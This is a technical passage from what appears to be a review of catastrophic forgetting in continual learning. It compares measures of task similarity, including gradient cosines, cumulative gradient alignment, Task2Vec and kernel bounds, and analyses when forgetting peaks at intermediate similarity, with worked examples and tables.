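A small gradient step on task B changes task A's loss by about −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B, where η is the learning rate. The first step on B therefore lowers task A's loss if the cosine between the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the cosine is negative. Reversing the sign of one task's residuals reverses the sign of the cosine but leaves every kernel measure unchanged. Graldi and colleagues likewise find that, with two tasks and any degree of feature learning, the errors and the cross-task kernel together determine how forgetting develops.

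A network with one weight, whose output equals that weight, illustrates the difference. Suppose task A's target is 1 and the network's output is 0.6, so task A's loss is 0.08. Task B has the same input and one of three possible targets, and the network trains on task B until it fits that target exactly.

| Task B's target | cos θ₁ | Gradient cosine at the start | Task A's loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
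| 0.9 | 1 | +1 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0.245 |
| 1.5 | 1 | +1 | 0.125 |

The overlap is complete in every row. The gradient cosine correctly separates the target of 0.9, which improves task A, from the target of 0.3, which damages it. It fails for the target of 1.5 because training first moves the output towards task A's target and then past it, while the cosine's sign at the start describes only the first step.

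The gradient cosine has another weakness when the network has learned task A well. If the network fits task A's training examples exactly, e_A and ∇L_A are zero and the cosine is undefined, although any drift would still raise the training loss. When e_A is merely small, the size of the cosine may have little to do with eventual forgetting. Doan and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that use loss gradients to protect old tasks, which is that a well-learned task receives little protection because its errors are small. Gradient cosines are more informative on test examples, where some error usually remains.

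Overlap still matters for the gradient cosine, because the inner product is zero if K_AB is zero. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separately varied how much two tasks' features overlapped and whether the features played the same role in both tasks. It found almost no loss of accuracy when the tasks shared no features, whichever way the roles were set.

Researchers who design training methods have drawn opposite conclusions from high overlap. Doan and colleagues treat it as a danger and use projection to remove it. Störk's algorithm lets a new task share an old task's directions when the mean squared cosine is above a threshold, and otherwise protects the old task. This makes sense if tasks with similar features also need similar answers, but the mean squared cosine cannot show whether they do. Störk's verbal description of the method instead uses a signed comparison of the tasks' targets.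 For language tasks, Störk replaces the subspace comparison with a test based on loss gradients.

*Elephant Neural Networks* (2023) starts from another approach, making the kernel between different inputs as small as possible. This would prevent harmful drift without needing to know its sign. But a network whose kernel was zero between all different inputs could not generalise from one example to another, so the paper relaxes the condition.

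### Gradient alignment over the whole of training

Since the sign can change during training, it is natural to add up the gradient products along the way. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, call the total "cumulative gradient alignment". For two tasks it is

G = Σₜ ηₜ E[∇L_A(wₜ) · ∇L_B(wₜ)],

where wₜ and ηₜ are the weights and the learning rate at step t of training on task B, L_A and L_B are average training losses, and E is an average over the random choices of data and training examples. They prove that the expected rise in task A's training loss is at most

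−G + ½ β M² Σₜ ηₜ².

M is an upper limit on the size of any single example's gradient, and β limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. In the proof, each step against task B's gradient changes task A's loss by −ηₜ times the gradient product, plus at most ½βM²ηₜ² from curvature. Adding up these changes gives the bound.

Positive accumulated alignment therefore lowers the bound on forgetting, and negative alignment raises it. Unlike most earlier theory, the result doesn't require a fixed kernel, a very wide network or a convex loss, but M and β must be finite, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge may be restrictive in practice. Bounding the rise in loss on new examples requires further terms for the gap between training and test performance.

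With a constant learning rate η, the curvature term after N steps is ½βM²η²N, so it grows in proportion to N and can be large. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the term. If the learning rate decays as c/(t + 1) within the task, the term is at most βM²c², however long training lasts.

When the steps are very small, the curvature term disappears and the rise in task A's loss equals −G. This follows from the chain rule and holds for any two smooth losses. In the one-weight example with a target of 1.5, G is 0.08 − 0.125 = −0.045, and task A's loss rises by 0.045. Cumulative gradient alignment is therefore closer to a record of forgetting than to a similarity between tasks that explains it. It depends on the whole path of training on task B, so nobody can compute it before that training ends.

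Zheng and colleagues measured accumulated alignment on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small images into ten tasks. With a constant learning rate, the alignment was large and positive, particularly for the earliest tasks. But forgetting was generally greater than with the decaying rates, which suggests that curvature outweighed the benefit of alignment. When the learning rate kept falling across all ten tasks, forgetting and −G were much closer to each other, which is consistent with the bound.

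They also tested GEM, a method that changes each update so that its inner product with the loss gradient of every earlier task is never negative. GEM forgot less and was more accurate than ordinary training when the learning rate was constant or restarted for each task. When the rate kept falling across tasks, neither method forgot much, but both had low accuracy because they learned the later tasks poorly.

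### Distance between labelling rules

In theoretical work, researchers often generate the labels themselves, so they can measure similarity by comparing the rules they used. If task A's labels are Φ_A w*_A and task B's are Φ_B w*_B, the obvious measures are the distance ‖w*_B − w*_A‖ and the angle between the two vectors. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt, and varies this angle from 0 to 90 degrees across sequences of five tasks. Forgetting was worse when later tasks were similar to the current one.

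This measure ignores the inputs. Suppose the network has reached w*_A and then fits task B exactly with no ridge penalty. The drift on task A is

δ_A = Φ_A V_B V_Bᵀ (w*_B − w*_A).

The factor V_B V_Bᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the rules that task B's inputs can reveal, and Φ_A keeps only the part that affects the outputs on task A's inputs. Two very different rules can therefore cause no drift if they differ only along directions that one of the tasks never uses, while a small difference can cause a lot of drift if task A's outputs are very sensitive to it. Lee and colleagues use a richer version in which a separate "teacher" network labels each task, so they can vary the similarity of the teachers' features independently of the similarity of their readouts.

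The exact rule that assigns labels is rarely known outside simulations. For example, nobody knows the exact function that assigns labels to photographs. The weights a network learns for each task are a poor substitute, because an overparameterized network can fit the same labels with many different weights.

### Task embeddings

A task embedding represents a whole dataset by a vector, so that the similarity of two tasks becomes a distance between vectors. Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, used an embedding called Task2Vec. They passed each task's images through a pretrained network, trained a new output layer on the resulting features, and computed the Fisher information of the pretrained weights. For each weight, this is roughly the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label. Averaging over the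 weights in each filter of the network gives a vector e, and the distance between two tasks is

d(e_A, e_B) = 1 − cos( e_A/(e_A + e_B), e_B/(e_A + e_B) ),

where the division is entry by entry. For example, embeddings of (1, 3) and (3, 1) become (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), whose cosine is 0.6, so the distance is 0.4.

Squaring the gradients removes their sign, so two binary tasks with the same images and opposite labels count as similar, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. This is reasonable for the networks they used, which have a separate output layer for each task, because the network only has to learn a new readout. With a shared output layer, the two tasks would conflict directly.

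Nguyen and colleagues built 120 sequences of five two-class tasks from each of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks on these sequences using methods designed to limit forgetting, and compared the final error with the total distance between consecutive tasks. On CIFAR-10, sequences with a greater total distance had slightly higher error, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.21 for the two methods tested. On MNIST there was no significant correlation.

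Task difficulty complicates this comparison because it correlated strongly with error on CIFAR-10 (0.86 and 0.69). The researchers therefore repeated the experiment using different orders of the same five tasks. Greater dissimilarity now correlated significantly with lower error in four of the eleven combinations of method, network and dataset (−0.20 to −0.26), which is the direction Doan and colleagues' argument would suggest. No combination showed a significant positive correlation.

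This is weak support for that argument. A correlation of −0.26 accounts for less than 7% of the variation in error. Nguyen and colleagues measured the final error over all tasks, which rises when a network forgets old tasks but also when it fails to learn new ones. In one of the sequences they examined closely, failure to learn new tasks was the main problem, and forgetting was mild. In another, learning a new task worsened performance on the task just before it but improved performance on the first task, which a sum of distances between neighbouring tasks cannot capture.

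More recent work on language models suggests the opposite. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares tasks by their function vectors, which summarise a task using the activity of some of the model's attention heads. Forgetting was greater when the function vectors were less similar. The similarity of the final layer's hidden states did not show this pattern, so two measures taken from inside the same model can differ in how they relate to forgetting.

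### Choosing a measure

The table shows what each measure takes into account. "Scale" means the measure changes if all of task B's feature vectors grow by the same factor or, for labelling rules, if the rules' weights do. "Sign" means the measure can distinguish pulling task A's outputs towards their targets from pushing them away.

| Measure | Inputs | Labels | Scale | Sign | Available before training on B |
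|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest principal cosine | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mean squared cosine | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frobenius norm of K_AB | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average correlation of paired features | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| CKA before and after training on B | Yes | Only through training | No | No | No |
| Cosine between loss gradients | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the first step | Yes |
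| Cumulative gradient alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance between labelling rules | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if the rules are known |
| Task2Vec distance | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

The entries for labels assume a single output. In classification, labels can affect the kernel measures by determining which output's gradient enters the calculation.

For a network in the lazy regime, one can avoid choosing among these measures. The kernel regression formula gives the whole drift vector δ_A before training on task B begins, and e_Aᵀδ_A + ½‖δ_A‖² then gives the change in task A's loss, including its sign. This calculation accounts for inputs, labels and scale together. It needs task B's labels and task A's remaining errors as well as the kernels, whereas principal angles need only the tangent features.

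## Why can identical tasks overlap completely and cause no forgetting?

Suppose task B has the same inputs and targets as task A. The tangent features are then the same too, so every principal angle is zero and the overlap is complete. But a network that has fitted task A already gives the right answers on task B, so the residual is zero, the weights don't move, and the network forgets nothing.

The absence of forgetting between identical tasks is consistent with the bound of Doan and colleagues, who note this case, but it contradicts the shorter claim that forgetting grows as tasks align. Drift requires both overlap and a residual, and making two tasks more alike tends to raise the overlap but lower the residual.

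### Overlap and residual

The cross-task kernel affects both factors. Suppose the network's outputs start at zero and there is no ridge penalty. After training on task A, the outputs on task B's inputs are K_BA K_AA⁻¹ y_A, where K_BA is the transpose of K_AB. Subtracting these from task B's targets gives the residual, so the drift is

δ_A = K_AB K_BB⁻¹ (y_B − K_BA K_AA⁻¹ y_A).

The kernel outside the brackets determines how far training on task B moves task A's outputs. Its transpose inside the brackets determines what the network already predicts for task B after training on task A. High overlap therefore exposes task A to larger changes, but it can also leave the network with less to learn on task B. Which effect is larger depends on the targets.

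Even for identical tasks, the residual is zero only if the network fitted task A exactly. With a ridge penalty, repeating the task moves the outputs closer to the targets. In the one-weight network with λ = 1 and a target of 1, the output rises from 0.5 after the first round of training to 0.75 after the second, so the drift reduces the error on task A.

### One feature vector per task

The smallest example that includes both effects has one input per task. Task A's tangent feature is the unit vector a, task B's is the unit vector b, and c = a·b is the cosine of the angle between them. The weights and outputs start at zero, and λ is zero.

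Fitting task A moves the weights to y_A a. The output on task B's input is then c y_A, which leaves a residual of y_B − c y_A. Fitting task B moves the weights by this amount along b, and a fraction c of the movement reaches task A's output:

δ_A = c (y_B − c y_A).

The overlap matrix is the single number c. The network fitted task A exactly, so any drift is harmful.

The effect of increasing c depends on the labels, and the table compares four rules for choosing them. Under the last rule, a fixed weight vector w* generates both labels, so y_A = a·w* and y_B = b·w*. Training on task A recovers only the part of w* that lies along a. In the table, the remaining part is assumed to have length 1 and lie in the plane of a and b.

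| Labels | Residual | Squared drift | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual held at 1 | 1 | c² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Equal: 1 and 1 | 1 − c | c²(1 − c)² | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Opposite: 1 and −1 | −(1 + c) | c²(1 + c)² | 0.012 | 0.56 | 2.92 | 4 |
| One linear rule | √(1 − c²) | c²(1 − c²) | 0.0099 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the residual is fixed, the weights always move the same distance, and only the fraction of that movement that affects task A varies. The squared drift therefore rises with the square of the cosine.

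When both tasks have the label 1, training on task A moves the output on task B's input towards 1 but leaves it short. At c = 0.9, that output is already 0.9, and raising it to 1 lifts task A's output from 1 to 1.09. At c = 0.1, task B's output has to rise by 0.9, but only a tenth of that rise carries over to task A, whose output again ends at 1.09. The drift is largest at c = 0.5, where task A's output ends at 1.25.

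With opposite labels, learning task A moves task B's output away from its target. At c = 0.9, task B's output starts at 0.9 and must fall to −1, which lowers task A's output from 1 to −0.71. Higher overlap now increases both factors, so the squared drift grows faster than c². If the sign of the output decides the class, the network gets task A wrong once c exceeds about 0.62. With equal labels it never gets task A wrong, so a measure based on accuracy would show no forgetting in the equal-label row.

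With a single linear rule, the residual on task B after learning task A is the sine of the angle between their features, a and b. Correcting that residual changes the network's output on task A in proportion to the cosine of the angle, so the drift on task A is the product of the sine and cosine. The drift is zero when the features are identical, because the network has nothing left to learn from task B, and its square peaks at 0.25 when the angle is 45 degrees.

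At c = 0.1 the four rows nearly agree. The network's prediction for task B is close to zero, so the residual is close to task B's label under any rule. When overlap is small, drift therefore grows with overlap, as long as task B's label isn't zero. Unrelated tasks may well fall in this range. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) note in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* that a randomly rotated vector in p dimensions has an average cosine of about 1/√p with the original, or 0.001 for a million dimensions. But the tangent features of real tasks are not random directions, and their overlap can be much higher.

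### Labels that fit the claim

Only the fixed-residual and opposite-label cases produce forgetting that keeps rising until overlap is complete. The bound of Doan and colleagues describes the fixed-residual case when everything except the cosine stays constant. Fixing the residual restricts the labels. If task A's label is 1, task B's label has to be 1 + c, so it moves away from task A's label, from 1.1 to 1.9, as the cosine c rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Alternatively, task A's label can be 0 and task B's 1, but then the network had nothing to learn from task A and has nothing to transfer.

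More generally, let q be the ratio of task B's label to task A's. The size of the drift is proportional to |c(q − c)|. It rises over the whole range from c = 0 to c = 1 only if q is at most 0 or at least 2. For ratios in between, the drift falls over part of the range as c increases. If q = 0.5, for example, there is no drift at c = 0.5, because training on task A already gives the right output for task B.

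Some linear rule fits any pair of labels as long as c is below 1, but the rule may need very large weights. The part of the rule that remains unlearned after task A has length at least |r_B|/√(1 − c²). At c = 0.9, this lower bound is 2.3 for the fixed residual, 0.23 for equal labels and 4.4 for opposite labels. As c approaches 1, the bound shrinks to zero for equal labels but grows without limit for the other two. At c = 1, no rule fits those two cases, because the tasks require different outputs for the same features. The claim therefore holds up to complete overlap when the tasks increasingly contradict each other.

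Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, exclude such contradictions by assuming that one weight vector of limited length fits every task. For two tasks learned once each, they find the most forgetting at intermediate angles, as in the last row of the table. In the image-classification experiments in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), forgetting also peaked at intermediate similarity.

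The two analyses differ because Doan and colleagues treat the residual as a separate factor, whereas in Evron and colleagues' analysis the shared rule makes it shrink as the overlap approaches 1. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound. That may be true for larger tasks, but it can't explain the difference here, because the bound is exact when each task has a single input.

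### The same task with new examples

In practice, a repeated task usually comes with new data. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, studied this case in the lazy regime. Both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution and label them with the same function, so only the samples differ. The network fits each sample exactly, and they measure forgetting as the rise in error on new inputs.

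Without noise in the labels, a second sample of the same size always lowers the error. But if task B's sample is much smaller than task A's, training on it raises the error by a factor of about

1/(1 − γ_B),

where γ_B lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the kernel and the size of task B's sample. The network ends up worse at the function than it was after task A, even though every example it has seen is correct. It is still far better than a network trained on task B alone.

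After task A, the network has small residual errors on inputs it hasn't seen. Training on task B corrects the errors on a few of these inputs, but the kernel spreads the corrections to other inputs, where they may be wrong. A large sample for task B limits the damage because it includes more of those other inputs.

In Karakida and Akaho's 2021 experiments, unequal sample sizes had a similar effect on ordinary networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error fell steadily from task to task when all tasks had the same number of samples, but not when a first task of 10,000 images preceded smaller ones.

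### The generalisation bound of Bennani and colleagues

A year before Doan and colleagues published their bound, Bennani and colleagues had used the same kernel framework to bound the error on new examples. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, these bounds "suggest that forgetting is more severe when tasks are dissimilar", which sounds like the opposite of what Doan and colleagues concluded. Bennani and Doan worked on both papers.

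For two tasks with n examples each, the bound on task A's expected loss after training on task B has the form

(λ²/n) r_Aᵀ (K_AA + λI)⁻¹ r_A + H/n + R + a term of order 1/√n.

The bound holds with high probability for a loss with bounded values and a bounded slope. The first term accounts for the ridge penalty, which prevents an exact fit. In that term, r_A is task A's residual before any training. The last term accounts for random variation in the sample. Task similarity affects the bound through H and R.

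H is the forgetting term:

H = r_Bᵀ (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ K_BA K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

This is ‖δ_A‖², the squared drift on task A's training inputs. In their proof, Bennani and colleagues label the factor K_AB K_BA "similarity between the tasks". So the 2020 bound already contains the squared drift that Doan and colleagues later split into overlap and residual. When the residual stays fixed, the squared drift increases with the cross-task kernel.

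R is the complexity term, and it is the source of the apparent disagreement. It limits the gap between training and test loss using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Apart from constants, task B contributes

√(tr(K_BB) · S_B) / n, where S_B = r_Bᵀ (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

and tr(K_BB) is the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries. (The theorem as printed leaves S_B outside the square root, but the proof puts it inside.) Bennani and colleagues call S_B the "NTK task dissimilarity". It is zero if task B repeats a task that the network has fitted exactly.

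S_B is best understood as the amount of work that task B still requires. When λ is zero, it equals ‖w_B − w_A‖², the squared distance that the weights move during training on task B. When λ is positive, it is at least as large as this. The bound of Doan and colleagues therefore implies that

‖δ_A‖² ≤ σ²_A,1 · cos²θ₁ · S_B.

The two papers focus on different factors in the same product. Doan and colleagues emphasise that the limit on drift rises with the cosine, while S_B grows with the residual. In the one-vector example with equal labels, the squared drift is c² times S_B, and S_B is (1 − c)². As c rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, c² rises from 0.01 to 0.25 to 0.81 and S_B falls from 0.81 to 0.25 to 0.01. Neither factor alone predicts the squared drift, which peaks at c = 0.5.

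S_B can also be high when there is no forgetting. If the two features are perpendicular and task B's label is 1, S_B is 1 but the drift is zero. S_B does not always reflect a difference between the tasks either. Making task B's feature ten times shorter, with the same residual, multiplies S_B by 100 without changing the angle between the two features.

The bound itself gives further evidence that R doesn't measure forgetting. Bennani and colleagues also analyse orthogonal gradient descent, a method that removes from each update any component that would change the outputs on stored examples of earlier tasks. They prove that, with a fixed kernel and enough memory to store every example, the outputs on old training data don't change. The bound for this method has no H term but still has a complexity term of the same form as R.

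Changing the order of tasks can move R and forgetting in opposite directions. Bennani and colleagues observe that alternating between two dissimilar tasks gives a larger bound than finishing one before starting the other. In the one-vector example with equal labels and c = 0.5, the sum of √S over the four stages is 1.5 for the order A, A, B, B and 1.875 for A, B, A, B. But task A's final output, which has a target of 1, is 1.25 in the first order and 1.0625 in the second. Alternating therefore raises the complexity term by a quarter but cuts the squared drift from 0.0625 to about 0.004.

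The complexity term adds a positive amount for each task that requires any learning, so it can't decrease when a later task repairs earlier damage. Karakida and Akaho call the bound conservative for a related reason, its "naive summation over single tasks".

Newer bounds in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) link dissimilarity to forgetting more directly, since they never decrease when a later task becomes less similar to the first. In an accompanying experiment, the model forgot more of the first task when the final task had more classes that were absent from the first. This resembles the equal-label row between c = 0.5 and c = 1, where tasks that share more also leave less to learn. But replacing shared classes with new ones changes both the overlap and the residual, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

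## When does forgetting peak at intermediate similarity?

When one linear rule generated the labels of two single-input tasks, the drift on task A was greatest with the inputs at 45 degrees to each other. Evron and colleagues proved a version of this result for tasks of any size, in a linear model that trains on each task until it fits the data exactly. This setting, continual linear regression, is "common in theoretical continual learning", according to *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025). The same algebra describes a network in the lazy regime, with tangent features in place of inputs.

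Whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity depends on how many spare dimensions the model has and on what makes the tasks differ.

### Learning as projection

An overparameterized linear model has many weight vectors that fit task A exactly. If the model has two weights and task A has one input, this solution set is a line. With more weights, it is a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set. Without a ridge penalty, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point, so training on task A projects the initial weights onto task A's solution set, giving w_A. Training on task B then projects w_A onto task B's solution set.

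Suppose that some weight vector w* fits both tasks. In the two-weight model, the two solution lines cross at w*, and the angle θ between them equals the angle between the two inputs. Let D be the distance from w_A to w*. Projecting onto task B's line leaves the weights at a distance D cos θ from w*. Their distance from task A's line is then

D cos θ sin θ = ½ D sin 2θ.

If task A's input has length 1, this is the size of the drift. The drift is largest at 45 degrees, where its square is D²/4. At small angles, w_A is already close to task B's line, so the weights hardly move. Near 90 degrees, the weights move far but almost parallel to task A's line, so task A's output hardly changes.

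### Which angles matter in larger tasks

Let P_A be the projection onto the weight directions that have no effect on task A's outputs, and P_B the same for task B. If the weights start at zero, the distance still to go after task A is w_A − w* = −P_A w*. Training on task B multiplies this by P_B, so the drift is

δ_A = −Φ_A P_B P_A w*.

Each principal angle θᵢ contributes to it separately. If all of task A's nonzero singular values are 1,

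‖δ_A‖² = ¼ Σᵢ Dᵢ² sin² 2θᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the length of the part of w_A − w* that lies in the plane of the i-th pair of principal directions. The squared drift is therefore at most a quarter of ‖w*‖², and some labels reach this limit when one of the angles is 45 degrees. Evron and colleagues give the maximum as an eighth, because they average over both tasks and task B has no error.

The formula also gives their necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding forgetting whatever rule the tasks share, which is that every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. Partial overlap is therefore harmless if it consists of some fully shared directions and some perpendicular ones. For example, if two 100-dimensional subspaces share 50 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, their mean squared cosine is 0.5 and there is no drift. If all 100 angles are 45 degrees, the mean squared cosine is also 0.5,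 but the drift can reach its maximum. The largest cosine is an even worse guide, since it is higher in the harmless case (1) than in the harmful one (0.71).

In Störk's simulations, forgetting rose with the fraction of shared directions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no single rule could fit both tasks.

### Repeated tasks and long sequences

The worst angle changes if the network returns to the same two tasks. Suppose it alternates between them for k stages and ends on task B. Each stage after the first multiplies the distance to w* by cos θ, so the squared error on task A is at most

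(cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ

for a rule of length 1. This is largest when sin²θ = 1/k. The worst angle is 45 degrees for two stages, 30 degrees for four and about 13 degrees for twenty, and the corresponding maximum falls from 0.25 to 0.11 and 0.019.

After one pass through both tasks, the limit on forgetting is 0.029 whether the angle between them is 10 or 80 degrees. After a second pass, it is still 0.028 at 10 degrees but only about 0.00003 at 80 degrees. This is because each stage of training moves the weights much closer to a joint solution when the angle is large, but barely closer when the tasks are nearly aligned. With enough repetition, forgetting therefore grows with alignment over most of the range, as Doan and colleagues concluded, although the amounts are small.

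A long sequence of tasks without repetition can cause much more forgetting than any single pair, even when neighbouring tasks are almost identical. Suppose that 90 tasks follow task A in the two-weight model, and that each task's solution line passes through w* and is rotated 1 degree from the previous one. The last line is then perpendicular to task A's. Training on the last task directly after task A would cause no forgetting. In the full sequence, however, each projection multiplies the distance to w* by cos 1°, or 0.99985, so 97% of the squared distance remains after 90 projections. All of it is now error on task A, which is close to the maximum possible.

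Evron and colleagues used a similar construction, with most of the tasks close to the first, to prove that the average forgetting over a sequence can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that when a fixed set of tasks repeats, either in a cycle or in random order, the worst possible forgetting shrinks towards zero as the number of stages grows.

### Random rotations

Evron and colleagues treat the angles between tasks as given. In many benchmarks, however, task B is a random transformation of task A, and the experimenter chooses the size of the transformation rather than the angles. Goldfarb and colleagues analysed this case in 2024.

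In their model, task A can have any inputs that span d of the p available dimensions. Task B has the same labels and the same inputs, except that a random rotation (which may include a reflection) has acted on them within a randomly chosen subspace. Two numbers describe the problem:

- α is the fraction of the p dimensions in which the rotation acts. The tasks are identical at α = 0, and at α = 1 the rotation affects every dimension.
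- β = 1 − d/p measures overparameterization. It is 0 when task A's data use every dimension and approaches 1 when they use very few.

The model learns task A and then task B, each to convergence. Divide the expected squared drift on task A by ‖Φ_A‖² ‖w_A‖², where ‖Φ_A‖ is task A's largest singular value, so that the scale of the data doesn't matter. The largest value over all choices of task A's inputs is

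α [2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)],

plus an error of order 1/p. Data whose nonzero singular values are all equal reach this maximum. The table gives its value when p is large.

| β | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
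| 0.95 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Limit as β approaches 1 | 0.035 | 0.0625 | 0.035 | 0 |

At β = 0, the formula reduces to 2α, so forgetting rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. As β approaches 1, the formula approaches α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5 and returns to zero at α = 1.

Forgetting is greater at intermediate similarity than at α = 1 only when the model is heavily overparameterized, with β above about 0.95. This means that task A's data span less than about a twentieth of the model's dimensions. When the model has twice as many dimensions as the data use (β = 0.5), or even ten times as many, forgetting increases with α over the whole range.

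### Why the number of dimensions changes the curve

When β is close to 1, the limit follows from the one-vector example with equal labels, where the squared drift was c²(1 − c)² and c was the cosine between the two features. The rotation acts on a subspace that contains about a fraction α of an input's squared length. In high dimensions, it makes this part of the input almost perpendicular to its original direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The cosine between the old and new inputs is therefore close to 1 − α, and substituting this for c gives α²(1 − α)².

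This also puts the peak at a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, whereas Evron and colleagues find it at 45 degrees. The results differ because this one keeps the labels equal as the angle changes, while theirs fixes the length of the weight vector that generates the labels.

A complete random rotation is harmless here because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, but in a small space they tend to overlap more. After a complete rotation, the average squared cosine between the two tasks' subspaces is d/p, or 1 − β, so it is 0.01 when β = 0.99 but 0.5 when β = 0.5. Goldfarb and colleagues give the example of one input in two dimensions, where a random rotation produces an average angle of 45 degrees. This is the worst case in Evron and colleagues' analysis, even though α is at its maximum.

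The average angle is only part of the explanation, because the rotation can also turn an input by more than 90 degrees. The cosine c is then negative, so raising the output on the original input lowers it on the rotated one, which conflicts with giving both the same label. Averaging c²(1 − c)² over all directions in the plane gives ½ + ⅜ = 0.875, the value in the table for β = 0.5 and α = 1. The average is 0.03 over rotations with a positive cosine and 1.72 over those with a negative one, so nearly all the forgetting in this example comes from this conflict.

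At β = 0, task A's data span every dimension, so each task has only one solution. Training on task B replaces task A's rule with task B's, and forgetting depends on the squared distance between the two rules, which averages 2α for a rule of length 1.

Extra dimensions therefore help most with completely rotated tasks, for which the maximum falls from 2 to 0. At α = 0.5, the maximum falls from 1 to about 0.06 but no further, so overparameterization alone does not eliminate forgetting.

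These values are for the worst choice of data at each β and are based on errors on training examples. Goldfarb and colleagues also simulated noisy random data and measured the error on new examples. Forgetting was again greatest at intermediate similarity with 3,000 dimensions, but with 500 it was greatest when the rotation was complete.

### Permuted digits and letters

The same 2024 paper tested whether ordinary neural networks follow this pattern, using MNIST digits and EMNIST, a harder dataset covering 26 handwritten letters. In each new task, a fixed random permutation shuffled the pixels inside a central square of the image. A square 0 pixels wide leaves the task unchanged, and one 28 pixels wide shuffles the whole image. As noted earlier, the tangent features of the original and shuffled digits become steadily less correlated as the square grows.

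The experiment trained two-layer networks of width 400 for 100 epochs on each task and averaged the results over 10 runs. Forgetting was greatest when the permuted square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide, which is between a third and three quarters of the image. It was lower when the permutation covered the whole image. This is evidence against the idea that forgetting simply rises with the overlap of tangent features, because as the square grew, the features became steadily less alike while forgetting first rose and then fell.

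The researchers then repeated the experiment with narrower networks, of width 20 for digits and 40 for letters. These could still fit the training data, and their test error on a single task was comparable to that of the wider networks. The peak in forgetting was less pronounced, and intermediate and complete permutations caused roughly equal forgetting.

The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the comparison is loose. In the linear model, β directly controls how much the two subspaces overlap. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that network width is a different quantity, related to β only through the theory of the lazy regime. Permuting pixels is also an unusual way to make tasks differ, since it leaves the labels and the task's difficulty unchanged for a fully connected network.

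### Distance between the true rules

Tasks can also have similar inputs but different rules. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) gave each task its own true weight vector, w*_A or w*_B, and drew all the inputs independently from the same Gaussian distribution. Each task has n examples with label noise of variance σ². Since n random inputs span n dimensions, β is now 1 − n/p. The researchers measured forgetting as the increase in squared distance from the true weights, which equals the increase in error on new, noise-free examples.

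For two tasks in an overparameterized model, the expected forgetting is exactly

(1 − β) (‖w*_B − w*_A‖² − β‖w*_A‖²) + nβσ²/(p − n − 1).

Forgetting rises linearly with the squared distance between the rules, so it does not peak at intermediate similarity. With β = 0.5, no noise and both rules of length 1, forgetting is −0.25 for identical rules, 0.75 for perpendicular ones and 1.75 for opposite ones. It is negative for identical rules because a second sample from the same task improves the model.

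The peak is absent because every pair of rules has the same input distribution. Making the rules more different increases the residual without reducing the overlap between the features, whereas the random rotations used by Goldfarb and colleagues also change the overlap.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the "intermediate" tasks in earlier studies may have shared features but needed opposite weights on them, a combination that causes more forgetting than having no features in common. This may explain some experiments, but it can't explain the 45-degree result, because a single rule fits both tasks there.

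The two theories also appear to disagree about overparameterization. In the formula of Lin and colleagues, forgetting goes to zero as the number of weights grows and the number of examples stays fixed. But Goldfarb and colleagues point out that the model in this limit performs no better than one that always predicts zero. Without noise, its expected squared distance from task A's rule after training on task A is β‖w*_A‖², which approaches its starting value, so the model has learned almost nothing that it could forget. When there are more examples than weights, the data determine the weights, and forgetting is the squared distance between the rules, much as it is for Goldfarb and colleagues at β = 0.

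### When a less similar task reduces forgetting

In longer sequences, Lin and colleagues found that forgetting can fall as two of the tasks become less similar. Their example has four tasks, A to D, whose rules all have the same length. Tasks A and B use the same features, while C and D use entirely different ones, so changing task B's rule affects only its distance from task A's. In the total forgetting of A, B and C, the coefficient of ‖w*_B − w*_A‖² is

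(1 − β)(β³ + β² − β).

Lin and colleagues state that this is negative, but it is negative only when β is below about 0.618, which means the model has fewer than about 2.6 weights per example. With more weights, greater distance between A and B increases forgetting as usual.

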